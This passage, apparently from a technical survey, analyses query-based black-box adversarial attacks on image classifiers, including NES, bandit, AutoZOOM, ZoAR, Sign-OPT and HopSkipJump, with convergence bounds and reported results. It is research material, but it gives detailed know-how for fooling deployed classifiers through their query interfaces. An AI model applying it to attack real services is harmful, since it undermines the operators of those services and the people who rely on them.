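where σ² is the variance of one estimate. More steps shrink only the first term. With m = 1, their bound stays above a constant multiple of σ² however small the steps are, so they let m grow with the square root of the total budget.

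The theorem for function values requires far larger batches than practical attacks use: at least d + 4 directions per step, or the whole query budget if that is smaller. On Inception-v3, an attacker with 10,000 queries would spend all of them on a single step, whereas the NES attack used 50 or 100 per step. The theorem also requires a very small smoothing parameter μ, below about 0.00003 for that budget if L = 1 and the objective can fall by 2.

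### Removing the large batches

In a paper on projected steps with noisy gradients, Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018) showed that the large batches were a requirement of the proof and not of the method. They assume that f is weakly convex, meaning that adding (ρ/2)‖x‖² makes it convex for some ρ. Every smooth loss qualifies with ρ = L. They measure progress with the Moreau envelope,

φ(x) = min over allowed y of f(y) + ρ‖y − x‖².

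If x̂ is the y that achieves this minimum, the gradient of φ is 2ρ(x − x̂). A small gradient means that x is close to a nearly stationary point.

The envelope makes the noise harmless because it compares each new image with x̂, which lies inside the allowed set. Projecting onto a convex set never moves a point further from anything inside that set. The squared distance from the new image to x̂ is therefore at most

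‖x − x̂‖² − 2ηĝᵀ(x − x̂) + η²‖ĝ‖².

Errors in ĝ average out in the middle term, and the last term is multiplied by η². Since progress is proportional to η, the attacker can make the noise as small as they like relative to progress by taking smaller steps, even with one direction per step. The fuller paper, *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions* (2018), calls the result surprising because the algorithm never computes the envelope.

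Davis and Drusvyatskiy's theorem covers any unbiased estimate with bounded squared length, so an attacker can apply it to the smoothed loss. If the gradient never exceeds length M and the slopes are exact, one Gaussian direction gives an average squared length of at most (d + 2)M². To make the envelope's gradient as small as r, the attacker then needs at most about

16ρ(d + 2)M²(f(x_0) − f*)/r⁴

steps. The factor d is the same as without projection, but 1/r² has become 1/r⁴. In the unconstrained problem, the scatter of the estimates shrinks along with the gradient. At the edge of a ball the gradient keeps its length, so the scatter never goes away. With the earlier illustrative numbers, the bound rises from 15 million steps to 12 billion.

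Ghadimi and colleagues' query total is also of order d/r⁴. Unlike theirs, the later proof allows the queries to be spread over many steps with rough gradient estimates, as in real attacks. It still covers only projected steps along the estimate itself, whereas most l_∞ attacks step along its sign.

### Losses that are only Lipschitz

When L is not finite, the standard approach is to apply the smooth theory to f_μ. If f has Lipschitz constant M, the gradient of f_μ has Lipschitz constant at most M√d/μ. But f_μ can differ from f by up to μM√d, so keeping the difference within a tolerance τ limits μ to at most τ/(M√d). At that value of μ, the bound on the smoothness constant is dM²/τ.

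The simple bound on the estimator also gets worse. A probe can change the loss by up to μM‖u‖, and the estimator divides this by μ and multiplies it by u, so its average squared length can be as large as about d²M². The number of steps is proportional to the product of the smoothness constant and this squared length, which gives

d³M⁴(f(x_0) − f*)/(τr⁴),

up to a constant. As Lei and colleagues note, Nesterov and Spokoiny gave the first bound for non-convex losses of this kind. The non-convex theorem for Random Noise Defense has the same d³.

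For smooth losses the corresponding factors are L and about d‖∇f‖², so only one power of d appears. One of the two extra powers comes from assuming that the loss could change at its maximum rate along every random direction, which is impossible for most directions in high dimensions. Gasnikov and colleagues report that, for central differences on a sphere, the gradient estimate's average squared length is at most a constant times dM², which reduces d³ to d².

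The other extra power of d comes from requiring f_μ to stay close to f, which forces μ to shrink as d grows. Goldstein stationarity avoids this requirement by accepting a point if some weighted average of the gradients within a distance δ has length at most r. Zhang and colleagues report that Kornowski and Shamir met this criterion in 2024 with about d/(δr³) queries, even with noisy function values. The d³ factor therefore reflects an early analysis and a stricter goal, and a lack of smoothness alone need not make the number of queries grow faster than linearly in d.

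### Power Homotopy

All of these non-convex guarantees allow a method to stop at a poor local minimum. Xu (2025), in *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations*, aims for the global one. In the notation used here, the method maximises

F(x) = E[exp(−N f(x + μu))],

where N is a positive constant. A large N gives the lowest losses most of the weight in the average. The method starts with a large μ, which lets it find distant low points, and shrinks μ at every step. Xu proves that for large enough N, and within any bounded region, every stationary point of F lies close to the global minimiser of f.

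The abstract gives the number of iterations as O(d²/ε₀²), where ε₀ here bounds the expected squared gradient of F. The corollaries print a different rate,

(d²/(ε₀b²))^{2/(1−2γ)},

where b is the smallest smoothing parameter and γ is a positive constant below ½ that sets how quickly the step size shrinks. Even as γ approaches zero, the exponent is 2, so the dependence is d⁴/ε₀². On an ImageNet image with 150,528 coordinates, the difference between d² and d⁴ is a factor of 23 billion.

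A small gradient of F is also weak evidence of success. Where the loss is high, exp(−Nf) is close to zero and almost flat, so F can have a tiny gradient far from any minimum. The theorem also doesn't cover Xu's image experiments. It requires a unique best point and a loss that grows without limit far from it, but the attack loss in those experiments is bounded because the perturbation passes through a tanh function.

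Xu tested the attacks on 100 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 classifier. The test was hard because each attack had to produce the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. Each method could use up to 33,000 queries per image, and a penalty in the loss limited the size of the change instead of a norm ball. The table gives the success rate and the average l_2 distortion of successful attacks, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1.

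| Method | Success | l_2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Power Homotopy | 78% | 35.8 |
| Same objective, fixed μ | 47% | 36.5 |
| Best earlier homotopy method | 67% | 28.1 |
| ZO-AdaMM | 61% | 104.9 |
| Raw steps (Ghadimi and Lan) | 80% | 180 |
| Square Attack | 98% | 169.6 |

Xu claims that Power Homotopy ranks first, but two methods succeeded more often, so the ranking depends on weighing success against distortion. Power Homotopy changed the images about a fifth as much as those two methods did. A distortion of 35.8, spread evenly over an image, is about 12 of the 255 brightness steps per coordinate. The comparison with a fixed μ is the most informative because the two algorithms differ only in whether μ shrinks, although Xu tuned the settings on just ten images.

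### Where attacks leave the theory

Many classifiers use the ReLU activation, max(0, t), which has a kink at zero. The logits of a network built from ReLUs and linear layers are piecewise linear in the image, so they are Lipschitz but not smooth. The smoothed loss is smooth, but with M = 2.7 and μ = 0.001 its guaranteed smoothness constant on Inception-v3 is 1.4 million, so a step size based on it would be too small to be useful.

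Weak convexity doesn't fully solve this either, because it allows kinks that bend upwards but not ones that bend downwards. The untargeted margin subtracts the highest of the other classes' scores, which creates a downward kink wherever two of those classes tie for highest, so it can violate the assumption even when the network's activations are smooth. The targeted margin adds a maximum, so it is weakly convex when the scores are smooth. With ReLUs, neither margin is weakly convex in general.

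Lei and colleagues say that the usual Lipschitz assumptions may fail in adversarial attacks, and they analyse a broader class of losses whose gradients can grow like a power of ‖x‖. Their convergence results cover convex losses with constraints and non-convex losses without them, so they don't cover an attack within a norm ball, which has both a non-convex loss and a constraint.

The attacker also has to choose the step size η without knowing L. Gasnikov and colleagues describe a 2026 method that sets η, the smoothing parameter and the batch size from the observed values, but its guarantee requires a convex loss and a feasible set of known diameter. Attackers usually tune η on sample images instead, which gives no guarantee for other images.

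A larger problem is that a stationary point need not be a successful attack. An image that the classifier labels correctly and very confidently may already be nearly stationary, because saturated probabilities make the loss almost flat. A method could then satisfy the theorem without changing the image.

Success doesn't require stationarity either. The attack stops as soon as f drops below zero, often while the loss is still falling steeply. A guarantee of success would need the opposite condition, that the gradient stays long for as long as the classifier is right. If its length is at least g until then, the safe step reaches f < 0 in about

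2L(d + 2)f(x_0)/g²

steps on average. The earlier safe-step estimate of 75,000 queries assumed exactly this, with g = 2.7. None of the theorems above supplies such a g for a trained classifier.

Ghadimi and colleagues' guarantee holds on average over many runs, so they propose running the method several times and using extra samples to find the best result. Checking a result is easier for an attacker, who needs only one query to see whether an image fools the model.

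### Does low effective dimension explain the difference?

The same puzzle arises with MeZO, which fine-tunes language models using only forward passes, although the worst-case bound contains a factor of about a billion. Gasnikov and colleagues mention a possible explanation, that convergence in practice may depend on a much smaller effective dimension, such as the number of directions in which the loss has curvature. They call this a hypothesis and do not apply it to attacks.

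The one-step calculation shows how it would work. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives. For a raw step along one Gaussian direction, curvature adds an average of

(η²/2)(‖∇f‖² tr H + 2∇fᵀH∇f)

to the loss, where tr H is the sum of the curvatures along all d axes. If every curvature equals L, then tr H = Ld and the factor d + 2 reappears. Otherwise the factor becomes d_eff + 2, with d_eff = tr H/L. A loss with curvature L in only 100 perpendicular directions would have a factor of 102 instead of 268,205. This doesn't conflict with the lower bound, whose hard quadratics curve in every direction.

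The NES results provide an indirect check on the curvature. With η = 0.01, a sign step based on 50 directions gains about 0.15 to first order. Because the signs are almost random, curvature reduces this gain by about (η²/2) tr H, or 0.00005 tr H. For such steps to make progress, tr H must usually be below about 3,000. If L = 1 in every direction, tr H would be 268,203.

Total curvature must therefore be low, but the loss could still curve in many directions. A loss with a curvature of 0.01 along every axis has a trace of about 2,700 and an effective dimension equal to d. Positive and negative curvatures could also cancel in the trace. Telling these cases apart would require measuring the curvatures of real attack losses, not just counting queries.

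Low curvature also leaves another cost of dimension untouched. Suppose the loss is perfectly linear and the attacker uses Q random directions in total. Lowering f to zero takes a movement of f(x_0)/‖∇f‖ along the gradient, but the whole change is about √(d/Q) times as long. To fit it inside an l_2 ball of radius ε, the attacker needs

Q ≥ d (f(x_0)/(ε‖∇f‖))².

With a budget of 4, this is about 2,300 directions on Inception-v3, and it grows in proportion to d however flat the loss is. The successful l_2 attacks by Ilyas and colleagues used about 1,470, probably because the loss on the attacked images was steeper than assumed here.

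The corners of an l_∞ ball are at an l_2 distance of ε√d from its centre, so d cancels. The same calculation then gives only 55 directions, or 86 with sign steps, whatever the image size, as long as the gradient length is the same. The real l_∞ attacks needed about ten times as many. Low curvature can therefore explain why large steps work, but the large size of the l_∞ ball may matter just as much for the low query counts.

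## What reduces the number of queries?

On Inception-v3, a gradient estimated from only the slopes along 50 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.014 with the true gradient. Ilyas and colleagues point out that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar derivatives and that the gradient changes slowly from one step to the next. An attacker can use these regularities to get a better direction from the same number of queries, usually by accepting some bias in return for less variance.

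### Searching a smaller space

Tiling divides the image into small square tiles. The attacker draws one random number per tile and colour, copies it to every pixel in the tile, and measures the slope as usual. With the 6-by-6-pixel tiles that Ilyas and colleagues use, an Inception-v3 image has about 7,500 adjustable numbers instead of 268,203.

In the worked example, f(x) = x_1² + 3x_2 has gradient (2, 3) at (1, 0). If both coordinates belong to one tile, the attacker can only measure the slope along (1, 1). That single slope gives the estimate (2.5, 2.5), which has a cosine of 0.98 with the true gradient. But if the gradient were (2, −2), the slope along (1, 1) would be zero, and the attacker would learn nothing however many queries they made.

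The general case depends on two numbers. Let m be the dimension of the smaller space, and let ρ be the cosine between the gradient and its projection onto that space. Tiling reduces the variance of the estimate from (d + 1)‖∇f‖²/q to (m + 1)ρ²‖∇f‖²/q, but it adds a squared bias of (1 − ρ²)‖∇f‖², which no amount of averaging removes. When q is far below m, the typical cosine with the full gradient is

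ρ√(q/m), compared with √(q/d) in the full space.

Tiling therefore helps whenever ρ² is larger than m/d, which for 6-pixel tiles means ρ above about 1/6. If ρ were 0.5, 50 tiled directions would give a cosine of 0.041, the same as about 450 ordinary directions. The bias would make tiling the worse choice only if the attacker used about 79,000 directions per estimate.

The bias matters more when the perturbation budget is small. To first order, an attacker confined to the smaller space must move 1/ρ times as far to reduce the loss by the same amount. With ρ = 0.5, the l_2 distance of 0.37 that the white-box attack needed would become 0.74, which is well within a budget of 4 but exceeds a budget of 0.5.

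Ilyas and colleagues tested the assumption behind tiling on 5,000 ImageNet images. They averaged each true gradient over tiles and found that the cosine similarity between the averaged and original gradients stayed relatively high, even for large tiles.

### AutoZOOM

*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) searches a smaller space through a decoder, a function D that turns a short list of numbers z into a full-size change, giving the altered image x + D(z). One version of D enlarges a small pattern by bilinear resizing. The other is the second half of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. The attacker trains the autoencoder on separate unlabelled images, without querying the target. AutoZOOM uses one random direction per step until the attack first succeeds, then several per step to reduce the distortion.

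The table shows results for targeted attacks on 50 ImageNet images. Distortion is the l_2 distortion per pixel at the first success, in units of 0.00001.

| Attack | Success | Average queries to first success | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO with resizing | 76% | 2,226,405 | 4.3 |
| ZOO with autoencoder | 92% | 1,588,920 | 17.2 |
| AutoZOOM with resizing | 100% | 14,229 | 12.6 |
| AutoZOOM with autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 | 13.6 |

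AutoZOOM needed over 99% fewer queries than ZOO, even though both searched a space of the same reduced size. The difference comes from how they move within that space. ZOO uses 256 queries for each update of 128 coordinates, while AutoZOOM uses two queries to update all 3,072 or so. Both used Adam with the same initial learning rate, and Adam moves each coordinate by an amount that depends little on the size of the gradient. If every entry of the gradient were equally large, AutoZOOM would make about 55 times as much first-order progress per query because its updates are much longer. Raising ZOO's learning rate might have reduced the difference. With resizing, AutoZOOM's first successes also had about three times the distortion of ZOO's.

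Tu and colleagues tested the effect of dimension separately by running AutoZOOM with and without the autoencoder. Searching the smaller space took 35% to 40% fewer queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the full-size attack did not succeed within 200,000 queries. They report a saving of at least 95% there, but 13,525 queries against the 200,000 limit is a saving of 93%.

On small images, the savings are much smaller than the reduction in dimension would suggest. The reduced space had a quarter of the original dimensions on MNIST and a sixteenth on CIFAR-10, so savings of 75% and 94% would be possible if it contained the whole gradient. If the number of queries is proportional to m/ρ², the measured savings imply that the space contained only about 40% of the squared gradient norm on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. These estimates are rough because Adam's steps don't follow that rule exactly.

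The autoencoder's advantage over plain resizing also varied. At the highest initial weight on the attack loss, the autoencoder cut the average number of queries from 624 to 259 on CIFAR-10, but only from 612 to 510 on MNIST. Tu and colleagues recommend resizing for practical tests of robustness because it needs no training.

### The bandit attack

NES discards its gradient estimate after every step, although successive gradients have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The bandit attack by Ilyas and colleagues keeps a running guess v of the gradient and corrects it a little at each step. The name comes from bandit optimisation, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the loss from that action. Here the action is the guess v, and its loss is lower the more closely v aligns with the gradient.

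At each step the attacker draws a random vector u of length about 1 and queries the model at two points,

x + μ(v + δu) and x + μ(v − δu),

where δ sets how far to explore around the current guess. If f_+ and f_− are the two losses, the update is

v ← v + κ ((f_+ − f_−)/(μδ)) u,

where κ is a learning rate. The attacker then moves the image against v, with a normalised step for l_2 or a sign step for l_∞, and projects it back into the ball. (The printed pseudocode has a sign error, which would make v point the wrong way.)

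If the loss is nearly linear between the probes, f_+ − f_− equals 2μδ∇fᵀu, which does not depend on v. Each update then adds one ordinary central-difference estimate to v, so v is the sum of every estimate since the start of the attack. The l_∞ version uses exponentiated gradients instead, but under the same approximation its v is the hyperbolic tangent of such a sum, which has the same signs as the sum itself. The method is therefore close to momentum without decay. Summing over many steps reduces the variance but adds bias, because the old estimates describe gradients at earlier images.

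Memory and tiling work well together. An attack that uses 1,117 queries measures about 558 directions. If the gradient stayed constant, the sum of the estimates from these directions would have a cosine of 0.046 with the gradient in the full space. With 6-pixel tiles the cosine would be 0.26ρ, where ρ is the fraction of the gradient's norm that lies in the tiled subspace. If ρ is 0.5, the cosine would be 0.13.

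Ilyas and colleagues compared the attacks on Inception-v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The averages cover only successful attacks, and the last column covers only the images on which NES succeeded.

| Budget | Attack | Failures | Average queries | Average where NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ | NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| l_∞ | Bandit, memory only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
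| l_∞ | Bandit, memory and tiling | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |
| l_2 | NES | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| l_2 | Bandit, memory only | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| l_2 | Bandit, memory and tiling | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

Average query counts can mislead when they include only successful attacks. Under l_∞, memory halves the failure rate but seems to save no queries, because the average now includes difficult images that NES never solved. On the images that NES did solve, memory reduces the average by 30%. If every failure is instead counted as the full 10,000 queries, the l_∞ average falls from about 3,570 for NES to 1,530 for the bandit attack with tiling, and the l_2 average falls from about 5,370 to 3,120.

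In the l_2 rows, tiling appears to matter more than memory under that budget. Memory alone reduces failures by only four percentage points, while adding tiling halves them.

The bandit attack's advantage over NES does not hold on every network. On VGG16 with an l_2 budget, the bandit attack failed on 17.2% of images and NES on 11.6%, although the bandit attack's successes took 594 queries instead of 1,244. If each failure is counted as using the full query budget, both attacks average about 2,200 queries per image. Ilyas and colleagues had tuned both attacks on Inception-v3 and reused the settings, so better tuning might change this result. The bandit attack also succeeded less often than NES in the targeted tests that Chen, Zhou and colleagues ran for their Frank–Wolfe attack.

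### Reusing old queries

The bandit attack remembers a direction. ZoAR, which Qiu and colleagues derived from their link between gradient estimation and reinforcement learning, remembers the queries themselves. It stores the random directions and scores from the last N steps and computes each estimate from all of them:

ĝ = (1/(Nq − 1)) Σ ((y − b)/μ) u,

where y is the score of the probe along u and b is the average of all the stored scores. Storage is cheap because the attacker can keep the seed of the random number generator and recreate each direction from it.

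Qiu and colleagues prove that the mean of this estimate is the average of ∇f_μ over the last N images. Reuse therefore lowers the variance by up to a factor of N but biases the estimate towards old gradients. If the cosine between two gradients is multiplied by 0.9 for every step between them, reusing six steps keeps 78% of the useful signal and cuts the noise to 41%. This is equivalent to using about 3.7 times as many directions per step, rather than six times. The gain peaks at a factor of 4.3, with about 12 steps. Momentum gave a factor of about five under the same assumption, so storing the queries has no clear advantage over averaging the estimates.

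The attack test used a two-layer network trained on MNIST. The table gives the average number of iterations to the first successful attack over five runs, for each of two update rules.

| Estimator | ZO-AdaMM | R-AdaZO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain forward difference | 6,530 | 2,330 |
| Average of the last six plain estimates | 3,690 | 2,330 |
| ZoAR without reuse | 3,260 | 1,240 |
| ZoAR with six steps of reuse | 1,100 | 856 |

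ZoAR was 5.92 times as fast as the plain method with ZO-AdaMM and 2.72 times as fast with R-AdaZO, measured in iterations, not queries. Each iteration used two random directions, and the plain method also queried the current image. The test follows the single-digit set-up used for R-AdaZO, so it shows little about how ZoAR performs on other images or larger networks. ReLIZO, which also reuses queries, did not succeed within the query limit.

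Much of the gain comes from the baseline b, since ZoAR was about twice as fast as the plain method even without reuse. On a linear loss, however, the averaged baseline would bring no benefit. With two probes, ZoAR's estimate simplifies to

((f(x + μu_1) − f(x + μu_2)) / (2μ)) (u_1 − u_2),

which is as accurate as a forward difference along one Gaussian direction, and that also takes two queries.

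The very large smoothing parameter, μ = 0.5, probably explains this. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, such a probe typically moves each pixel by half its range. The average score around the image can then be very different from f(x). Subtracting f(x) therefore leaves part of the loss's overall level in the estimate, the same problem as in the one-point form, while subtracting the average score removes most of it. At μ = 0.001, f(x) is usually close to the average, so the gain should be much smaller.

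### Using curvature

A gradient step scales the gradient by the same factor in every direction, although the loss may curve sharply in some directions and hardly at all in others. Newton's method instead multiplies the gradient by the inverse of H, the matrix of second derivatives, which shortens the step where curvature is high. H has d² entries for a d-dimensional input, so an attacker can't measure it directly on a large image.

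Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*, estimate H from the same scores as the gradient. Their method, ZoVH, computes

Ĥ = (1/(q − 1)) Σ ((y − b)/μ²) uuᵀ,

again with the average score as b. To see why it works, expand the score along u. The slope term is odd in u, so its product with uuᵀ averages to zero. The curvature term is (μ²/2)uᵀHu, and its product with uuᵀ averages to μ²H plus a multiple of the identity matrix. Subtracting b removes that multiple, which is why the average score is the only constant baseline that leaves this estimate unbiased for the curvature of f_μ. Subtracting f(x) would not be enough.

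The attacker then steps along (Ĥ + λI)⁻¹ĝ. The λI term makes the matrix invertible even though the q directions give no information about curvature in the rest of the space. Using the same queries for Ĥ and ĝ creates a further bias, because their errors are correlated. ZoVH reduces this bias by multiplying each direction's curvature term by a gradient estimate that leaves that direction out.

Qiu and colleagues tested ZoVH on a two-layer MNIST network, with three queries per iteration and ten runs. It needed 403 iterations on average, compared with 1,629 for the plain method and 1,045 for HiZOO, which uses only the diagonal of H. ZoAR needed 538, and ZoVH without reuse needed 536. The plain method's results varied widely, with a spread of 610 iterations.

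Curvature may not have produced the improvement. ZoVH's step is ĝ/λ minus a correction that contains only inner products between different random directions. The method's formula for the inverse is exact when these directions are perpendicular, but the correction is then zero and the step is just a rescaled gradient estimate. On a 784-pixel digit, two Gaussian directions have a typical inner product of 28, compared with a squared length of 784, so the correction is usually small.

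The rescaling itself may have helped. With λ = 0.1, ZoVH's steps are about ten times as long as plain steps with the same learning rate, and every method's rate came from the same four values between 0.01 and 0.1. Qiu and colleagues also found on synthetic functions that most of the gain came from the averaged baseline.

### Natural gradients

Zeroth-order natural gradient descent replaces H with a matrix that describes how the classifier's answers respond to changes in the image. If p_c is the probability of class c, the matrix is

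F = Σ_c p_c ∇log p_c (∇log p_c)ᵀ.

F is a Fisher matrix, like the one in natural evolution strategies, but it describes the classifier's output instead of the attacker's random probes. For a small change w to the input, ½wᵀFw approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the classifier's probabilities shift. The step along (F + λI)⁻¹∇f gives the largest first-order fall in the loss for a given combination of that shift and the distance moved.

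The attacker can estimate F without extra queries if the service returns every class's probability. Each probe then measures the slope of log p_c for every class c, and multiplying each slope by u gives an estimate of the corresponding gradient in the formula.

With only two classes, the correction cannot improve the direction. Let g be the gradient of the logit lead, which the attacker wants to lower, and p the true class's probability. Then F is p(1 − p)ggᵀ, and the natural gradient is

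g / (λ + p(1 − p)‖g‖²).

The corrected gradient points along g but is longer when the classifier is very confident. The extra length would help an attack whose steps depend on the gradient's length, but not one with normalised or sign steps, which discard it. With more classes, the correction can also change the step's direction.

Estimation noise limits the benefit. With 50 directions on Inception-v3, the squared length of each estimated gradient is about 5,400 times too large, so the attacker has to choose λ to suit the noise. Inverting a noisy matrix also adds bias, even when the matrix is correct on average. Because every estimate is a weighted sum of the same 50 directions, F and H contain no information about any part of the gradient outside the span of those directions.

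### Borrowing a gradient from another model

A surrogate is a model, trained for a similar task, whose gradient the attacker can compute without querying the target. It can reduce the number of queries even when its gradient is poorly aligned with the target's. If the cosine between the two gradients is 0.1, they are 84 degrees apart, but random sampling would need about 2,700 directions to find an equally good estimate on Inception-v3.

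Attackers can combine the surrogate with random directions by measuring the slope along v and along q random directions perpendicular to it. Projecting the gradient onto all these directions gives an expected squared cosine of

α² + (1 − α²)q/(d − 1).

With α = 0.1 and 50 random directions, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.0002, so nearly all the benefit comes from the surrogate. If α is zero, the one direction taken from the surrogate is wasted.

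Prior-guided random gradient-free attacks instead tilt every random direction towards the surrogate's gradient:

u = √λ v + √(1 − λ) w,

where w is a random unit vector perpendicular to v, and λ, between 0 and 1, now sets the degree of trust in the surrogate. Setting λ = 1/d gives the same average weight to v as to any other direction, as in ordinary sampling. With λ = 0.5, α = 0.1 and 50 directions, the cosine with the true gradient is about 0.099, compared with 0.014 for ordinary sampling. Moving along v alone would give 0.1, so the random part adds nothing here. It matters when the surrogate is poor, because it keeps the attack moving even if v is perpendicular to the gradient.

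The attacker can test the surrogate before relying on it. Slopes along ordinary Gaussian directions are typically about ‖∇f‖ in size, so a few of them give a rough estimate of the gradient's length. Dividing the slope along v by that length estimates α, which the attacker can use to raise or lower λ.

This method greatly reduces the variance, but it biases the estimate towards v. If the surrogate is wrong in the same way each time, this bias doesn't cancel over many steps as random errors do. The measured slopes limit the harm, because their sign shows which way along v lowers the loss. A misleading surrogate therefore mostly wastes queries and part of the distortion budget.

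Qiu and colleagues note that Cheng, Wu and Zhu's prior-guided methods take the vector v from the attacker's own earlier gradient estimates, which requires no further queries and no surrogate model.

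## What changes when the model returns only a label?

Without scores, the attack loss is 1 when the model gives the right label and −1 when it gives a wrong one. A small probe almost never changes the label, so the two queries in a finite difference almost always return the same value, which makes the estimated slope zero.

With the margin used in the earlier examples, the original image is about 0.37 from the decision boundary, where the label changes. A Gaussian probe with μ = 0.001 typically moves the image 0.001 towards or away from the boundary, so crossing it would take a draw 370 standard deviations from the mean. For one probe in a thousand to cross, μ would have to be about 0.12, and each probe would then move an Inception-v3 image an l_2 distance of 62.

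Smoothing does not help far from the decision boundary, because a smoothed two-valued loss is nearly flat there. At the boundary, about half of all small probes change the label, however small μ is. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the model already misclassifies and probe near the boundary.

### Averaging labels over noise

Ilyas and colleagues adapted NES to this setting by using the stability of the label in place of a score. The attacker adds random noise of up to 0.001 to every pixel, repeats this 50 times, and records how often the model returns the target class. If the service returns a ranked list of labels, the target's average rank gives a finer score. NES then estimates the gradient of the resulting score.

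The average changes only where the noise sometimes flips the label, so the attack has to stay close to the decision boundary. Like the variant for partial scores, it starts with an image of the target class and gradually moves that image towards the original, shrinking the limit on the l_∞ distance between them from 0.5 to 0.05.

On Inception-v3, the attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. At the earlier price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, that is about $6,500 per image. A version that also received the top class's score succeeded on 93.6% of 1,000 images, with a median of 49,624 queries. The label-only median was about 54 times higher, close to the 50 noisy copies needed for each substitute score.

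As with repeated queries against Random Noise Defense, the attacker would learn more by spending those 50 queries on new directions.

### Distance to the boundary as the objective

The OPT attack replaces the two-valued loss with D(θ), the distance from the original image to the nearest misclassified point in direction θ. It is the smallest λ > 0 at which the model mislabels

x + λθ/‖θ‖.

If the boundary is flat and 0.37 away at its closest, a direction at an angle φ to the shortest route meets it at a distance D = 0.37/cos φ. A typical random direction on Inception-v3 has a cosine of 0.002, so if it points towards the boundary, it meets it at a distance of about 190. Turning the direction θ slightly changes D slightly, so the attacker can measure the slope of D.

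Cheng, Le and colleagues apply the Gaussian estimator to D, averaging over 20 directions. To measure D in a new direction, the attacker starts at the previous distance. If the label there is still correct, they move outwards in 1% steps until it changes. If it is wrong, they move inwards until it is correct. Binary search then narrows the interval.

Against a ResNet-50 classifier on 100 ImageNet images, OPT reduced the average l_2 distortion to 6.98 after 71,100 queries and 3.11 after 237,342. Boundary Attack, an earlier method that takes a random walk along the boundary, reached 3.77 after 260,797 queries. A white-box attack reached 1.94. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, however, OPT finished with slightly larger distortions than Boundary Attack.

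The method also works on models that have no useful gradient. A boosted decision tree's scores change only in jumps, so the difference in score between two nearby inputs would usually be zero, but the distance to the boundary still varies. Cheng, Le and colleagues attacked such a model on MNIST and reached an average distortion of 0.55 after 32,230 queries.

### Sign-OPT

OPT needs a binary search for every direction. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) avoids most of these searches by measuring only whether D rises or falls. The attacker moves the old distance D(θ) along the new direction θ + μu and queries the model once. A wrong label means the boundary is no further away in the new direction, so the sign is −1. A correct label counts as +1, although this can be wrong if the line enters and leaves a misclassified region before that distance.

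The gradient estimate is then

ĝ = (1/q) Σ sign(D(θ + μu_i) − D(θ)) u_i,

with q = 200 in their experiments. Each direction takes one query, and the attacker needs binary search only to measure D after each update, plus some queries to choose the step size.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, say that using signs significantly reduces the accuracy of the estimate. Their own formula suggests that the loss is modest. For perpendicular directions, they derive an expected squared cosine with the true gradient of

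(1/d)(2(q − 1)/π + 1).

With 200 directions on Inception-v3, a gradient estimate built from signs has a typical cosine of 0.022 with the true gradient, compared with 0.027 for one built from exact slopes. The attacker can make up the difference by using about 1.6 times as many directions. If measuring a distance takes 8 to 16 queries, replacing it with a one-query sign should therefore cut the total number of queries by a factor of 5 to 10.

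Cheng, Singh and colleagues report the same saving. The table shows their average l_2 distortions for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet images.

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 30,000 queries | 160,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 209.63 | 17.40 | 4.62 |
| OPT | 83.85 | 16.77 | 4.27 |
| Sign-OPT | 23.19 | 2.99 | 1.21 |

The white-box attack in the same comparison averaged 1.51, so with enough queries Sign-OPT found smaller changes than a method with full access to the gradient. This probably reflects the limits of that particular white-box attack.

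The convergence theorem is much weaker than these results. It bounds the expected gradient length by a constant times

√d/√T + d/√q

after T steps. The second term does not shrink as the attack continues. Bringing it down to 1 would take d² directions per step, or about 23 billion on these images.

### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, work directly with a misclassified image x_t next to the boundary. They estimate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it, from the labels of random probes:

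v = (1/q) Σ φ(x_t + μu_i) u_i.

Here u_i is a random vector of length 1, and φ is +1 if the probe is still misclassified and −1 otherwise. Adding the directions whose probes stay misclassified and subtracting the others gives a vector that points, on average, away from the correct class.

One source of bias is the boundary's curvature, because a probe of nonzero length can land on the wrong side of the flat plane that the normal describes. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that the cosine between the average estimate and the true normal is at least

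1 − 9L²μ²d²/(8‖∇f‖²),

so this bias disappears as μ shrinks.

The other source of bias is that binary search never places x_t exactly on the boundary. A random unit vector has a component of only about 1/√d along the boundary's normal, so a probe of length μ moves the image about μ/√d towards or away from the boundary. If x_t is much further from the boundary than that, nearly all the probes return the same label, so the attacker cannot make μ arbitrarily small.

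Chen, Jordan and Wainwright set μ to the image's current l_2 distance from the original, divided by d. They stop the binary search when the remaining interval is that distance divided by d^{3/2}, which equals μ/√d. The search takes 28 queries on Inception-v3. In tests on a CIFAR-10 network, probes 10 or 100 times longer or shorter than their chosen length gave less accurate estimates on average. (The base length in these tests is ten times the one in the main formula.)

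With L = 1, a gradient of length 2.7 and this choice of μ, the curvature guarantee is informative only when the image is within about 2.5 of the original. At a distance of 10 on Inception-v3, each probe changes a typical pixel by only 0.00000007, which is close to the resolution of 32-bit arithmetic. If the attacker had to save each probe as an ordinary image file, almost every pixel would round back to its previous value.

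The attack subtracts the average label from each φ to reduce variance when the probes fall unevenly on the two sides of the boundary. It then moves along v by the current distance divided by √t, where t counts the iterations, and halves this step until the new image is misclassified. A binary search between this image and the original finds the boundary again. The number of directions starts at 100 and grows with √t, so 25,000 queries allow about 50 iterations.

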